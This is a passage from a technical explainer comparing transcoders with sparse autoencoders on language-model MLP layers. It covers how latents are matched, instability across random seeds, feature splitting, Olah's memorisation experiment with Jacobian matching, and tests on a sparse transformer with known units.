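Var(|x|) = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12

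corr(z₁, |x|) = (1/24) / √(5/48 × 1/12) = 1/√5 ≈ 0.45

By symmetry the figure for z₂ is the same. With a threshold of 0.7, decoder cosine therefore reports a match for both transcoder latents, and activation correlation reports none for either. (Even the choice between correlation and cosine matters here. The cosine similarity of the activations, which leaves out the step of subtracting the means, is 1/√2, or about 0.71, which would just count as a match.)

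Now take an SAE on x. Its latents can't be negative, but x can, so it needs one latent for positive values and one for negative values. Their activations are ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), exactly the activations of the two transcoder latents. (One latent that reads x + 1, with a constant −1 added back at the end, would also reconstruct x. Its average activation would be 1 instead of 1/2 for the pair, so an L1 penalty favours the pair.)

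| Transcoder latent | Compared with | Decoder cosine | Encoder cosine | Activation correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | the single latent of the SAE on y | 1 | not comparable | 0.45 |
| ReLU(−x) | the single latent of the SAE on y | 1 | not comparable | 0.45 |
| ReLU(x) | the positive latent of the SAE on x | not comparable | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(−x) | the negative latent of the SAE on x | not comparable | 1 | 1 |

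The latent z₁ has the same causal effect as the latent of the SAE on y for half of the inputs. Subtracting the SAE latent's contribution sets y to zero on every input. Subtracting z₁'s contribution sets y to zero when x is positive and changes nothing when x is negative.

Whether a transcoder latent has a match also depends on how many partners the matching rule allows. Under a one-to-one rule, only one of the two transcoder latents can be paired with the SAE latent, and the other has no match even though its decoder cosine with it is 1. If the rule allows groups, the two transcoder latents together match the SAE latent exactly, since z₁ + z₂ = |x| on every input.

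All three dictionaries perform their own tasks perfectly, so none of these mismatches comes from a training failure. The SAE on y has one latent where the transcoder has two because the MLP maps two kinds of input to the same output, and you can't tell from y alone which kind it was. We should expect the same mismatch in a real MLP wherever several input patterns lead to the same output direction.

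### Where to put the threshold

A threshold is easiest to defend when the similarities fall into two well-separated clusters, because any threshold between them gives about the same count. Often the similarities don't separate this way. Leask and colleagues chose 0.7 for their GPT-2 SAEs and 0.4 for those from Gemma Scope after exploring the data. The choice can change the count considerably. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* used a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 to get the earlier figure that 78% of MLP neurons have a copy in the 32,000-latent transcoder. The figure is 86% with a threshold of 0.5 and 56% with 0.9.

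A transcoder latent and an SAE latent can both match the same neuron without matching each other. Suppose each has a decoder cosine of 0.7 with the neuron. Each lies about 46 degrees from the neuron, so they can lie 91 degrees from each other, with a cosine slightly below zero. To guarantee a cosine of 0.7 between them, both would need a cosine of at least 0.92 with the neuron. Studies that compare each dictionary with a common reference, such as the known vectors in *Sparse Transformer*, therefore give limited evidence about whether the dictionaries' latents match each other.

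### Two SAEs already disagree

Any count of missing matches needs a baseline, because training the same kind of dictionary twice doesn't give the same latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights.

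They ran the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoders and once on the decoders, and counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared, and only 30% for an SAE with about 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B. Taking each latent's nearest neighbour instead gave almost the same share, so the strict pairing rule doesn't explain the low overlap.

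Training more SAEs only slowly reduces the share of latents without a counterpart. Among nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted well where it would fire. Its assigned partner in another SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on fragments inside longer, often non-English words. On average, though, latents that recurred in more SAEs were easier to describe.

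How much SAEs trained from different seeds disagree depends on the training recipe. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with wider dictionaries and with more active latents per token, and more overlap with longer training. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of small L1-trained SAEs on GPT-2 had found that over 90% of latents were shared. The disagreement is large for some of the dictionaries that people now use most.

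Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of training data instead. They trained SAEs on 5 million to 50 million activations from Gemma 2 2B and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Even the SAEs trained on the least data came fairly close to the reference on reconstruction. But for one kind of SAE, BatchTopK, only 2% of latents had a strict match in the reference after training on 5 million activations, and 29% after 50 million. A researcher who compares a well-trained transcoder with an SAE trained on too little data might therefore find few matches, even though the SAE's reconstruction error gives no sign of a problem.

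More data may not remove the disagreement entirely. Ghosh and colleagues prove that two training runs converge on the same latents under four conditions, one of which is that all the best solutions to the training problem contain the same latents. If several dictionaries reach the same lowest loss, even unlimited data won't determine which one a run finds. Training runs may also stop at different solutions that are good but not the best, which is how Paulo and Belrose explain their results.

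These numbers have a milder interpretation. Gerasimov and colleagues, cited by Ghosh and colleagues, found that the unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction and concentrate in small subspaces that recur across seeds. Two SAEs might then have corresponding groups of latents that span the same plane in activation space, even though the individual latents don't match because they point in different directions within it.

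SAEs trained on the MLP output are the most relevant baseline for a comparison with transcoders. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* trained two of these at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with 262,144 latents each and different seeds. Only 4.8% of latents recurred with both cosines above 0.7, and most of those were close copies of the output directions of single neurons. These copies recurred 83% of the time, and all other latents 1.2% of the time. So at this layer, nearly every SAE latent that isn't a neuron copy would fail to match if the SAE were retrained with a new seed. Transcoders also change with the seed, so instability in both methods affects a comparison between them.

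Shared starting weights can cause the opposite mistake, because they could make the latents of two dictionaries similar for reasons that have nothing to do with the network. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Gemma Scope team that it had initialised all of its SAEs with the same seed, and they suspect that this helped another group to match latents between neighbouring layers. Latents can stay partly aligned with their starting directions after training. In one of the TopK transcoders in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, the encoders of latents that weren't neuron copies had a median cosine of 0.48 with their random starting directions.

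### How dictionary size changes the latents

Public transcoders and SAEs often differ in size, and size alone changes which latents appear. One effect is feature splitting, in which several narrow latents in a larger dictionary replace one broad latent in a smaller dictionary. Bricken and colleagues saw this with a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger SAE, three latents replaced it: one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text.

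Splitting can make a latent appear unmatched when matches are judged by activation correlation. Suppose a rare latent is either on or off, and another latent is on for a fraction q of the tokens where the first is on, and on no others. Their correlation is about √q. If a larger dictionary splits the first latent into two equal parts, each part has a correlation of about 0.71 with the original, just enough to pass a threshold of 0.7. If it splits the latent into three equal parts, each correlation is about 0.58 and none passes the threshold. The original latent would then appear to have no counterpart in the larger dictionary, even though the three parts together cover it completely.

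Absorption is a related effect. Paulo and Belrose give the example of an SAE with one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The general latent may stay off on "lion", even though the word starts with L. Sparsity encourages this, because the "lion" latent can include the "starts with L" direction in its own decoder direction, so only one latent has to be active instead of two. The general latent then has exceptions that its label doesn't suggest. By the same √q rule, its correlation with an intact version drops below 0.7 once it has lost just over half of its tokens. The "lion" latent may also fail to match on decoder cosine, because its direction now includes the "starts with L" direction.

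It is unclear how common absorption is at MLP layers. Paulo and Belrose found no sign of it in their MLP SAEs, but warned that researchers had mostly used the available test on the residual stream. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that its transcoders don't show splitting or absorption by default.

Leask and colleagues studied the effect of size more systematically, using eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, and two Gemma Scope SAEs on a larger model. They asked whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further.

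Their first method, stitching, moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a latent lowers the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, they call it a novel latent, because it adds information the smaller SAE lacked. If the error goes up, they call it a reconstruction latent, because it duplicates information the smaller SAE already represented. Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted latents by their highest decoder cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller SAE, which predicted the effect on the error reasonably well.

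In the SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE with 768. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller SAE had cosine similarities to it of only about 0.3. When this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. This is good evidence that the smaller SAE was missing information, and stronger evidence than a low cosine similarity alone. The same test would be useful for a transcoder latent with no match, to see whether the SAE reconstructs y unusually badly on the tokens where that latent fires.

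Leask and colleagues couldn't simply add reconstruction latents, so they swapped them in groups. They linked any two latents, one from each SAE, whose decoder cosine similarity was above the threshold, and swapped each linked cluster as a whole. Some clusters were ordinary splits, where one latent in the smaller SAE matched several in the larger one. Others included a latent in the larger SAE that resembled several in the smaller one. We would expect this if the larger SAE had learned combinations, like those of colour and shape discussed earlier, but splitting can't explain it.

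To look for combinations directly, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and described each of 49,152 decoder directions using about four of its latents. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into pieces for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's pieces, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The pieces also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size.

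Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible latents, and they recommend choosing the size to suit the task. The stitching results support the claim about completeness well. The evidence on indivisibility is weaker because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and whatever is specific to Einstein may be in the other 45%. Being able to decompose the Einstein direction into pieces also doesn't show that the network builds it from them.

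### The missing measurement

No one appears to have published a count of how many transcoder latents have a counterpart in an SAE from the same layer. The closest studies compare transcoders and SAEs in other ways. Dunefsky and colleagues judged how many latents of each kind were interpretable. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) compares reconstruction, interpretability scores and how well latents detect chosen concepts. Mazur and colleagues had matched transcoders and SAEs that would be nearly ideal for such a count, but compared only their sparsity and error.

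To get a useful count of unmatched latents, researchers would need to train a transcoder, an SAE on x and an SAE on y with the same width, sparsity and training data, using at least two seeds for each. They could then compare the transcoder's encoder with that of the SAE on x, its decoder with that of the SAE on y, and its activations with those of both SAEs, allowing matches between groups of latents as well as pairs. They would also need to recompute the baseline for each measure. For example, the 4.8% figure for Gemma 3 4B requires agreement on both encoders and decoders, but a transcoder and an SAE on y can only be compared on decoders, which is an easier test to pass.

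## Does a missing match mean that the two methods contradict each other?

A missing match usually doesn't mean that the two methods contradict each other. Suppose a transcoder has a latent for semicolons in citations, an SAE for the same MLP has no such latent, and the difference persists under every reasonable choice of measure, threshold and seed. If people claim only that both dictionaries are accurate and sparse, both claims can be true. A contradiction would require much stronger claims, and most of those are doubtful. But a transcoder can clearly misrepresent an MLP while predicting its outputs well, as a small experiment by Olah shows.

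### Two accurate sums can use different latents

Write the transcoder's prediction of y as Σ z_i d_i, and the reconstruction by an SAE on the MLP output as Σ z′_j d′_j. By the triangle inequality,

‖Σ z_i d_i − Σ z′_j d′_j‖ ≤ ‖y − Σ z_i d_i‖ + ‖y − Σ z′_j d′_j‖

If both errors on the right are small, the two totals are close to each other. Nothing follows about the individual terms.

Two dictionaries can reconstruct the vector y = (1, 1, 0, 0) exactly using different latents. One might contain the directions (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), and the other (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, ½, −½, −½), each alongside many other latents for other inputs. Either pair adds up to y. Both sums use two latents with activations of 1, and all four directions have length one, so the sparsity penalty is also the same. Yet each direction in one pair has a cosine of only 0.5 with each direction in the other, so a researcher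 using the usual threshold of 0.7 would find no matches among these latents.

*Methodological disaster zone* points out that even zero error and a fixed level of sparsity don't determine an SAE's features uniquely. Real dictionaries have some error, which leaves even more room for different sums. Mazur and colleagues compared transcoders and SAEs at three depths of their image generator, in both its image stream and its text stream. In all six comparisons, the transcoders' error was about the same as the SAEs' at the same sparsity, or slightly lower. Each of those MLP outputs therefore has two sparse descriptions of similar quality, and the errors don't show whether the latents match.

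Claims about information don't conflict either. If one latent fires on semicolons in citations and another fires on all semicolons, both labels can be correct.

### What a contradiction would take

Now suppose someone says that the transcoder's semicolon latent is a unit that the MLP computes, and someone else says that the SAE lists the units of the MLP's output. Even these two statements conflict only if all of the following hold:

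- Both statements concern the same site and the same data.
- Each dictionary is complete, so a unit missing from its list doesn't exist.
- Only one set of units can be right.
- Whatever the MLP computes as a unit also appears as a unit in its output.

Under these assumptions, the semicolon unit must appear in y, and a complete list of y's units must include it. The SAE's list doesn't include it, so at least one of the methods is wrong. If we drop any of the assumptions this argument uses, the contradiction disappears. The argument needs only the SAE to be complete; the transcoder's completeness matters when an SAE latent has no match.

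### Are the claims about the same site and the same data?

Comparing a transcoder with an SAE on the residual stream is the easiest way to produce a false contradiction, because the SAE has to reconstruct everything accumulated there, while the transcoder has to predict only the MLP's output, y.

Suppose an earlier layer wrote a direction for Polish surnames into the residual stream with strength 5, and the current MLP adds nothing along it. An SAE that left this direction out would have an extra squared error of 25, so training strongly favors a latent for Polish surnames. A transcoder that wrote the direction with strength 5 would also have an extra squared error of 25, because the MLP's output y doesn't contain it. The latent should therefore appear only in the SAE, and the missing match only shows that the information came from an earlier layer.

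This situation seems to be common in later layers. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) traced where residual-stream latents come from in the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, they found the most similar decoder direction in each of three other SAEs: those for the previous layer's residual stream, the current MLP's output and the current attention output. A close match only in the previous residual stream suggests that the layer just passed the latent along. A close match only in the MLP or attention output suggests that the layer created it. Close matches in both the previous stream and one of these outputs suggest that the layer processed something already there.

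They then checked which of these possible sources were active when the latent was active. From about layer 16, latents whose only active source was the previous residual stream became more common. Latents whose only active source was the MLP were most common around layer 18 and then declined. In the earliest layers, many latents had no active source.

Laptev and colleagues used SAEs throughout, so their results don't show how many of these latents a transcoder would lack. Separately trained SAEs can also miss each other's latents, and few latents may have seemed to come from attention partly because of how the researchers trained the attention SAEs. However, they also ran a causal check by removing a latent's likely source from the hidden state and seeing whether the latent switched off. Choosing the most similar source worked much better than picking one at random from the five most similar,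 so the similarities do carry information about where latents come from.

The same check would work for a missing match. If the SAE latent still fires after someone removes the MLP's output, the MLP didn't write it, at least on that input. The MLP may still read it. For example, if the SAE latent fires on Polish surnames, a transcoder latent could have an encoder that responds to those surnames and a decoder that promotes the word "Warsaw". Its encoder would then be related to the SAE latent, but its decoder wouldn't match the SAE latent's decoder.

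Differences in training data can also leave a latent without a match. A transcoder trained on text full of academic papers is more likely to learn a citation latent than an SAE trained on children's stories, though each dictionary may describe its own data well.

### Is either dictionary complete?

The training objective itself prevents an SAE from being complete. Suppose part of y lies along a direction perpendicular to the active latents, with strength c. An SAE with an L1 penalty could add a latent for this direction with activation z. That would change the loss from c² to

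(c − z)² + λz

which is smallest at z = c − λ/2. If c is less than λ/2, the best activation is zero. With λ = 1, for example, the SAE does better to ignore any such component weaker than 0.5, however meaningful it is. A TopK SAE with k = 64 similarly leaves out whatever would have come 65th. The transcoder has its own cutoff and makes its own errors, so it can include a weak component that the SAE leaves out. The semicolon latent could then be a real part of y that the SAE lacks, which would refute only the claim that the SAE is complete.

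Making dictionaries larger doesn't clearly solve this. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, growing a transcoder's dictionary about 30-fold, from 32,000 to a million latents, only slightly more than doubled the number that recurred with a new random seed, from 9,800 to 22,000. Paulo and Belrose, who also compared seeds, conclude that people should treat an SAE's latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than an exhaustive list of what the model uses.

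The missing latents may not matter much for prediction. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction, have little individual effect on the model's predictions, and mostly respond to rare surface details of the text. An SAE that lacks some of these latents can still summarize y well, but we can't conclude that a unit doesn't exist just because it is missing from the SAE's list.

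### Can only one set of units be right?

Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed in a synthetic model with known true features that SAEs trained with different seeds can find the same subspace but divide it into different latents. It then makes little sense to ask which SAE has the right latents. A transcoder and an SAE could also divide a subspace differently without either being wrong about y.

Two very different transcoders can also predict the same MLP equally well, in which case the loss gives no reason to prefer either. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* describes training one transcoder in the usual way and another whose encoder directions started as slightly noisy copies of the MLP neurons' input directions. The second reached the same loss faster. In a dictionary of about 256,000 latents, the share with an encoder cosine above 0.5 to some neuron was 11% with the usual starting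 weights and 92% with the neuron-based ones.

Even the number of latents that look robust depends on the training recipe. With about 262,000 latents, a TopK transcoder had 21,000 that recurred across seeds, while a JumpReLU transcoder had 67,000. Both had about 13,000 to 14,000 neuron copies, so nearly all of the difference came from other latents. Someone who insists that there is only one right set of units needs a reason to trust one recipe over the other. (Perspectivists, who hold that several descriptions of one system can all be true, would reject the assumption outright.)

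Two transcoders with equal loss can still differ in faithfulness, because one may respond to changes in x as the MLP does while the other does not.

### Do the steps of a computation appear in its output?

The absolute-value example has already shown that two steps can write the same direction, so that an SAE on the output needs only one latent for both. Steps can also cancel. Consider an MLP whose output follows a number x from 0 to 1 and then levels off:

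y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

A transcoder needs two latents for this, since a single ReLU would keep rising. One has the decoder direction +1 and the other −1. At x = 3, the first contributes 3 and the second contributes −2, so y = 1. But y is never negative, so an SAE on y needs only one latent, with the direction +1.

The transcoder's negative latent therefore has no match in the SAE, and making the SAE larger or training it better would not produce one. The latent still describes a real step in the computation, because removing the corresponding neuron changes the output at x = 3 from 1 to 3. The SAE is also correct, because its one latent describes y completely and exactly.

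A missing match does not mean that the two methods contradict each other, because the SAE describes the result of the MLP's computation and the transcoder describes how the MLP arrives at it. We should expect a match only if each intermediate step left a separate trace in the result, and there is no reason to think that happens in a layer that adds up thousands of contributions.

### Three ways to explain a missing match

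If a missing match isn't caused by the way someone measured it, there are three possible explanations.

The two methods may describe different things, as with the surname latent from an earlier layer or the step that cancels part of another step. A reader can accept both dictionaries if they know which site each one describes and whether a latent is meant to be a step in the computation or a part of the result.

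Two dictionaries whose latents don't match may be equally good ways to encode the same thing, as when they divide one subspace differently. If a group of latents from each dictionary spans the same subspace, and removing either group has the same effect on later layers, the choice between them is mostly a matter of convenience. If retraining with a new seed changes the individual latents but leaves the subspace in place, there is little reason to attach much importance to any one latent.

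One dictionary may also be wrong. The SAE may lack something that y contains, or the transcoder latent may describe a step that the MLP never takes. Researchers can check latents against a list of true units in the special model built for *Sparse Transformer*, but they can't do this in most language models. Olah's experiment is useful because it shows a false step in a network whose real steps we know exactly.

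### Olah's experiment with a repeated data point

Olah's network takes the absolute value of each input x_i with two neurons, as in the earlier example, and does nothing else. In the basic version of the data, each x_i is either zero or, with a fixed probability, a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly the latents it should, one for each neuron. (Olah used a sparsity penalty based on the tanh function, which levels off for large activations and therefore comes closer to counting active latents. With an ordinary L1 penalty, the transcoder used its spare capacity to learn duplicates.)

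He then replaced some of the inputs with copies of a single point

p = [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, …]

The network has no special way of handling p. It takes the absolute value of each coordinate, as it does for any other input. But when 5% of the inputs were copies of p, the transcoder learned a latent that contributes

p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

to the output. It fires on p and produces p. (Here λ scales the latent's input and b is its threshold, so this λ has nothing to do with the sparsity penalty.)

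For example, if λ = 1 and b = 2, the activation at p is 3 − 2 = 1, because p·p = 3. The output is then p, which is correct. The faithful solution needs three active latents for this input, one for each coordinate that equals 1, whereas the memorising latent is enough by itself.

This only helps if the three ordinary latents stay off when the input is p. In Olah's run, they had rotated so that they did. For example, the latent for the first coordinate could compute ReLU(x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃), which is zero at p but still equals x₁ when x₁ is positive and the other two coordinates are zero. Other inputs where several of these coordinates are active at once now give wrong answers, but these are rare if the data are sparse.

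The shortcut fails when the input moves away from p. At 0.9p the memorising latent's activation is 2.7 − 2 = 0.7, so it produces 0.7p, while the true output is 0.9p. Setting the first coordinate of p to zero causes a larger error. The network's first three outputs become (0, 1, 1), but the memorising latent switches off and the transcoder, with its ordinary latents rotated as above, gives (0, ½, ½). A researcher using this transcoder would wrongly conclude that the network's second and third outputs depend on the first input.

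A transcoder can memorise a point p that the network hasn't memorised only if p recurs in the transcoder's training data and training rewards sparsity. Olah varied how often p recurred and how strongly training rewarded sparsity, and found that the product of the two controlled whether memorising latents formed. This makes sense because the total reward for memorising p depends on how often p occurs and how much training rewards each avoided latent. If p makes up 5% of the data and memorising it avoids two active latents each time, the average number of active latents falls by 0.1.

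To measure memorisation, Olah took the length along p of each latent's contribution at p and subtracted the contribution's largest value on any of the first three coordinates. He counted negative results as zero. An ordinary latent that writes 1 on one coordinate scores zero, because its length along p is only 1/√3. The memorising latent with λ = 1 and b = 2 scores √3 − 1, or about 0.73. Olah calls the measure crude, and it works only because he already knows which point to look for.

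Latents for particular data points aren't always mistakes. Real language models very likely memorise some text, and a good transcoder should then have latents for it. An engineer who found a latent for a standard software licence would have to look at the MLP to find out whether the model or only the transcoder had memorised the licence.

### A match can be false too

An SAE trained on the output of this network could also learn a latent for p. Since p has no negative entries, its absolute value is p, and 5% of the network's outputs are exactly p. The SAE latent would correctly show that y often contains this pattern, which is true regardless of how the network produced y.

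The transcoder latent writes the same direction and fires on the same inputs as the SAE latent, so the two would match on both decoder cosine and activation correlation. But someone who interprets the transcoder latent as a step in the network's computation would wrongly conclude that the network has a detector for p.

If the transcoder is instead faithful and has only the ordinary latents, the SAE's latent for p has no match, even though neither dictionary is wrong. In this example, the dictionaries match only when the transcoder is mistaken. Matching can't show whether a latent is a real step in the network's computation, because the same regularity in the data can shape both dictionaries.

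### Jacobian matching

Olah's proposed remedy is to compare how the transcoder and the MLP respond to small changes in the input. At p, the MLP's Jacobian on the first three coordinates is the identity matrix, since each output follows only its own input. The memorising latent's Jacobian with λ = 1 is a 3×3 block of ones, because raising any one of the three inputs raises all three outputs:

| | True Jacobian at p | Memorising latent |
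|---|---|---|
| Effect on y₁ of changing x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Effect on y₂ of changing x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Effect on y₃ of changing x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Jacobian matching adds a penalty to the transcoder's loss:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²_F

This is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two matrices. At p it equals 6, because each of the six off-diagonal entries contributes 1. Computing the full Jacobians of a large layer would take a great deal of computation, so Olah uses an equivalent that takes little computation to estimate. He picks a random direction v and penalises ‖J_MLP v − J_TC v‖², the squared difference between the two responses to a small step along v. Averaging this over many random directions gives the full penalty up to a constant factor.

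The method is well justified for a single ReLU layer. The Jacobian stays the same when the layer's weights change in ways that don't affect what it computes, such as reordering its neurons, or doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights. Across many inputs, the Jacobian also shows which neurons are active together.

Jacobian matching would also penalize the earlier latent that reads x₂ where the MLP neuron reads x₁. When both are active, the neuron's derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0, while the latent's are 0 and 1. The Jacobian penalty is therefore 2, even though the output error is zero.

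In Olah's experiment, adding the penalty removed the memorising latent, but the ordinary latents for the three coordinates stayed slightly rotated. He doesn't present the method as an ideal solution.

A transcoder can learn to match the Jacobian without learning the mechanism. It can use latents with large weights and very negative biases, which are barely active but change steeply. Even a latent with ordinary weights can do some of this. ReLU(x₁ − 0.99) is 0.01 when x₁ is 1, so it adds very little to an L1 penalty, but it adds 1 to the derivative there. The tanh penalty discourages such latents. Olah also suggests penalising each latent's contribution to the Jacobian, but he doesn't test this.

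A perfect match may also be undesirable, because superposition adds small components to the Jacobian. If an MLP computes one feature using ten neurons that also help with other features, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large component for the active feature and nine small ones that a transcoder need not reproduce.

### How far this carries over to language models

Olah's note contains no experiment on a language model, so it shows that false steps can form but not how often they do. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* gives some evidence about real transcoders. The Gemma 3 4B transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the MLP's, and nearly all of the agreement came from latents that copy single neurons. Superposition could explain a low similarity, so it is more useful to compare this figure with the similarity that was achievable.

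For each token, the researchers also kept only the MLP's most active neurons, as many as the transcoder had active latents. In the late layers of all six Gemma transcoders they tested, these neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder on similarity to the full Jacobian. The researchers then calculated the best score that any approximation with that many components could reach, and the neurons achieved most of it. So the limit on the number of active latents explains much of the gap between 0.3 and a perfect score of 1, but it doesn't explain why the transcoder did worse than the same number of neurons.

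That makes the third explanation, a mistaken transcoder latent, a serious possibility when the unmatched latent isn't a neuron copy. Another experiment from the same paper gives a related warning sign. It looked for latents that track a character's position within a line. At layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, seven of the eight clearest ones rose and fell with position much as a single neuron did. Most of these also had the neuron's weights, but one responded similarly without having similar weights. It may read the information from a different place than the neuron does, though nobody has tested this.

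Other latents that aren't exact copies look more legitimate. When Gemma 3 4B was asked to translate the Russian word for "red", three neurons at layer 22 were active, each of which also responded to unrelated things. The transcoder had latents that combined two to four neurons and responded specifically to red. Among a neuron's activations, the ones where such a latent also fired formed a clear cluster. So the latent may be capturing a real joint effect of several neurons. The researchers treat this as preliminary evidence that transcoders can separate meanings that individual neurons mix.

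A direct test is to change x in a way that ordinary text wouldn't, then compare the transcoder's response with the MLP's. This can expose false steps like the latent for p, but it can't prove that the steps are right. In a toy example from *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, a network computes a logical function of four inputs in two steps, and a cross-layer transcoder reproduces it perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without using any latents for the second step. A reader suggested trying inputs outside the permitted values, where the two might give different answers. The reply was that different procedures can agree there too, just as a program that multiplies by repeated addition can agree with one that uses the method taught in school.

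Interventions inside the component give stronger evidence. In that toy network, disabling the connection between the two steps breaks the original computation, which shows that the second step depends on the first. Some researchers also require that removing a latent always correspond to some possible change in the original weights. The latent for p fails this test, because no change to the absolute-value network would make it ignore p without changing its response to other inputs. Most sparse dictionaries probably contain latents that would fail such a strict test, so it is better to use it on individual latents that an important conclusion depends on.

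### Faithfulness and simplicity

Olah separates worries about whether a transcoder captures the network's real mechanisms, which he calls mechanistic faithfulness, from worries about whether it captures them in the simplest way. A dictionary that covers a smooth curve with hundreds of separate latents may be accurate about the mechanism but hard to read. He thinks this makes the network harder to understand, whereas a failure of faithfulness undermines the reason for doing mechanistic interpretability. He adds that faithfulness is probably a matter of degree and that many worries involve both faithfulness and simplicity.

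When two codes describe the same subspace equally well, researchers can choose whichever is simpler to work with. But a latent for a step that the network doesn't perform is unfaithful, and convenience doesn't make up for that. Training can make a transcoder simpler but less faithful. On p, the memorising latent gave a simpler account than the three ordinary latents, which lowered the sparsity penalty.

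The last row of the table below has no failed assumption because the contradiction in that case is real, and we have to reject the interpretation of the transcoder latent.

| Outcome | Assumption that fails | Observation that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions: another component wrote the information | Same site | The SAE latent still fires after someone removes the MLP's output |
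| Different questions: steps merge or cancel in y | Each unit of the computation appears as a unit in the output | Removing the responsible neurons changes y as the transcoder predicts, and the SAE still reconstructs y well |
| Equally good codes | Only one set of units can be right | Groups of latents span the same subspace and have the same effects, while individual latents change with the seed |
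| The SAE is missing something | The SAE is complete | The SAE's error rises on the tokens where the transcoder latent fires |
| The transcoder latent isn't a real step | None | The MLP and the transcoder respond differently when someone changes the inputs that the latent reads |

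## What have experiments comparing the two methods found?

Nobody has a list of the true steps inside an ordinary language model, so most experiments compare SAEs and transcoders indirectly. They measure how easily people can describe the latents, how much the model's predictions worsen when a dictionary replaces an MLP, or how closely the latents follow the MLP's neurons. The exception is *Sparse Transformer*, which trained a language model whose weights directly show the vectors that each MLP writes.

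### A language model with known units

The model has five layers and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. It learned from TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. Each MLP computes

y = V_out TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

The MLP has 8,192 neurons, and TopK keeps the eight most active and sets the rest to zero. Neuron i has an input direction k_i (a row of V_in) and an output direction v_i (a column of V_out). Every MLP output is therefore a sum of at most eight of the v_i with positive weights, which is the kind of sum that both SAEs and transcoders are trained to find.

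This design guarantees the form of y but not that the neurons are interpretable. To test whether they are, the researchers had a language model describe 100 neurons from the texts on which they fired most strongly, then use each description to pick out other texts on which the neuron fired. The language model was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for the neurons of an ordinary transformer with the same prediction loss and 50% for guessing. One neuron responds to loud noises and another to the moral at the end of a story. The neurons also contribute to the model's predictions. For 15 of 16 prompts, a small set of neurons preserved at least 95% of the probability of the model's original prediction after the researchers switched off all the others. The median set had 12 neurons.

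The researchers then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the MLP in the middle layer. Both had 8,192 latents with eight active, like the MLP, and both had to produce y. The transcoder's mean maximum cosine similarity to the true output directions was 0.709, and the SAE's was 0.465. Random directions would score about 0.27 by the formula given earlier for chance similarities. The transcoder also had a lower normalised squared error, 0.010 compared with 0.038 for the SAE.

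The ranking stayed the same across sparsity levels and training recipes, with three seeds for each version. One recipe, Matryoshka, trains each nested subset of the latents to reconstruct the target on its own.

| Recipe | Transcoder's similarity to true output directions | SAE's similarity | Transcoder's error | SAE's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active | 0.709 | 0.464 | 0.009 | 0.036 |
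| TopK, 4 active | 0.661 | 0.378 | 0.024 | 0.068 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.720 | 0.469 | 0.007 | 0.025 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.701 | 0.411 | 0.010 | 0.045 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.559 | 0.365 | 0.036 | 0.053 |

This is a failure of the SAE rather than a result of the two methods answering different questions. Each active neuron adds its own direction to y, so the units of the computation are also the units of the output. The true output directions would also make a valid SAE decoder, with the right number of latents and the right sparsity. Yet most of the decoder directions the SAE learned are not vectors that this MLP adds together.

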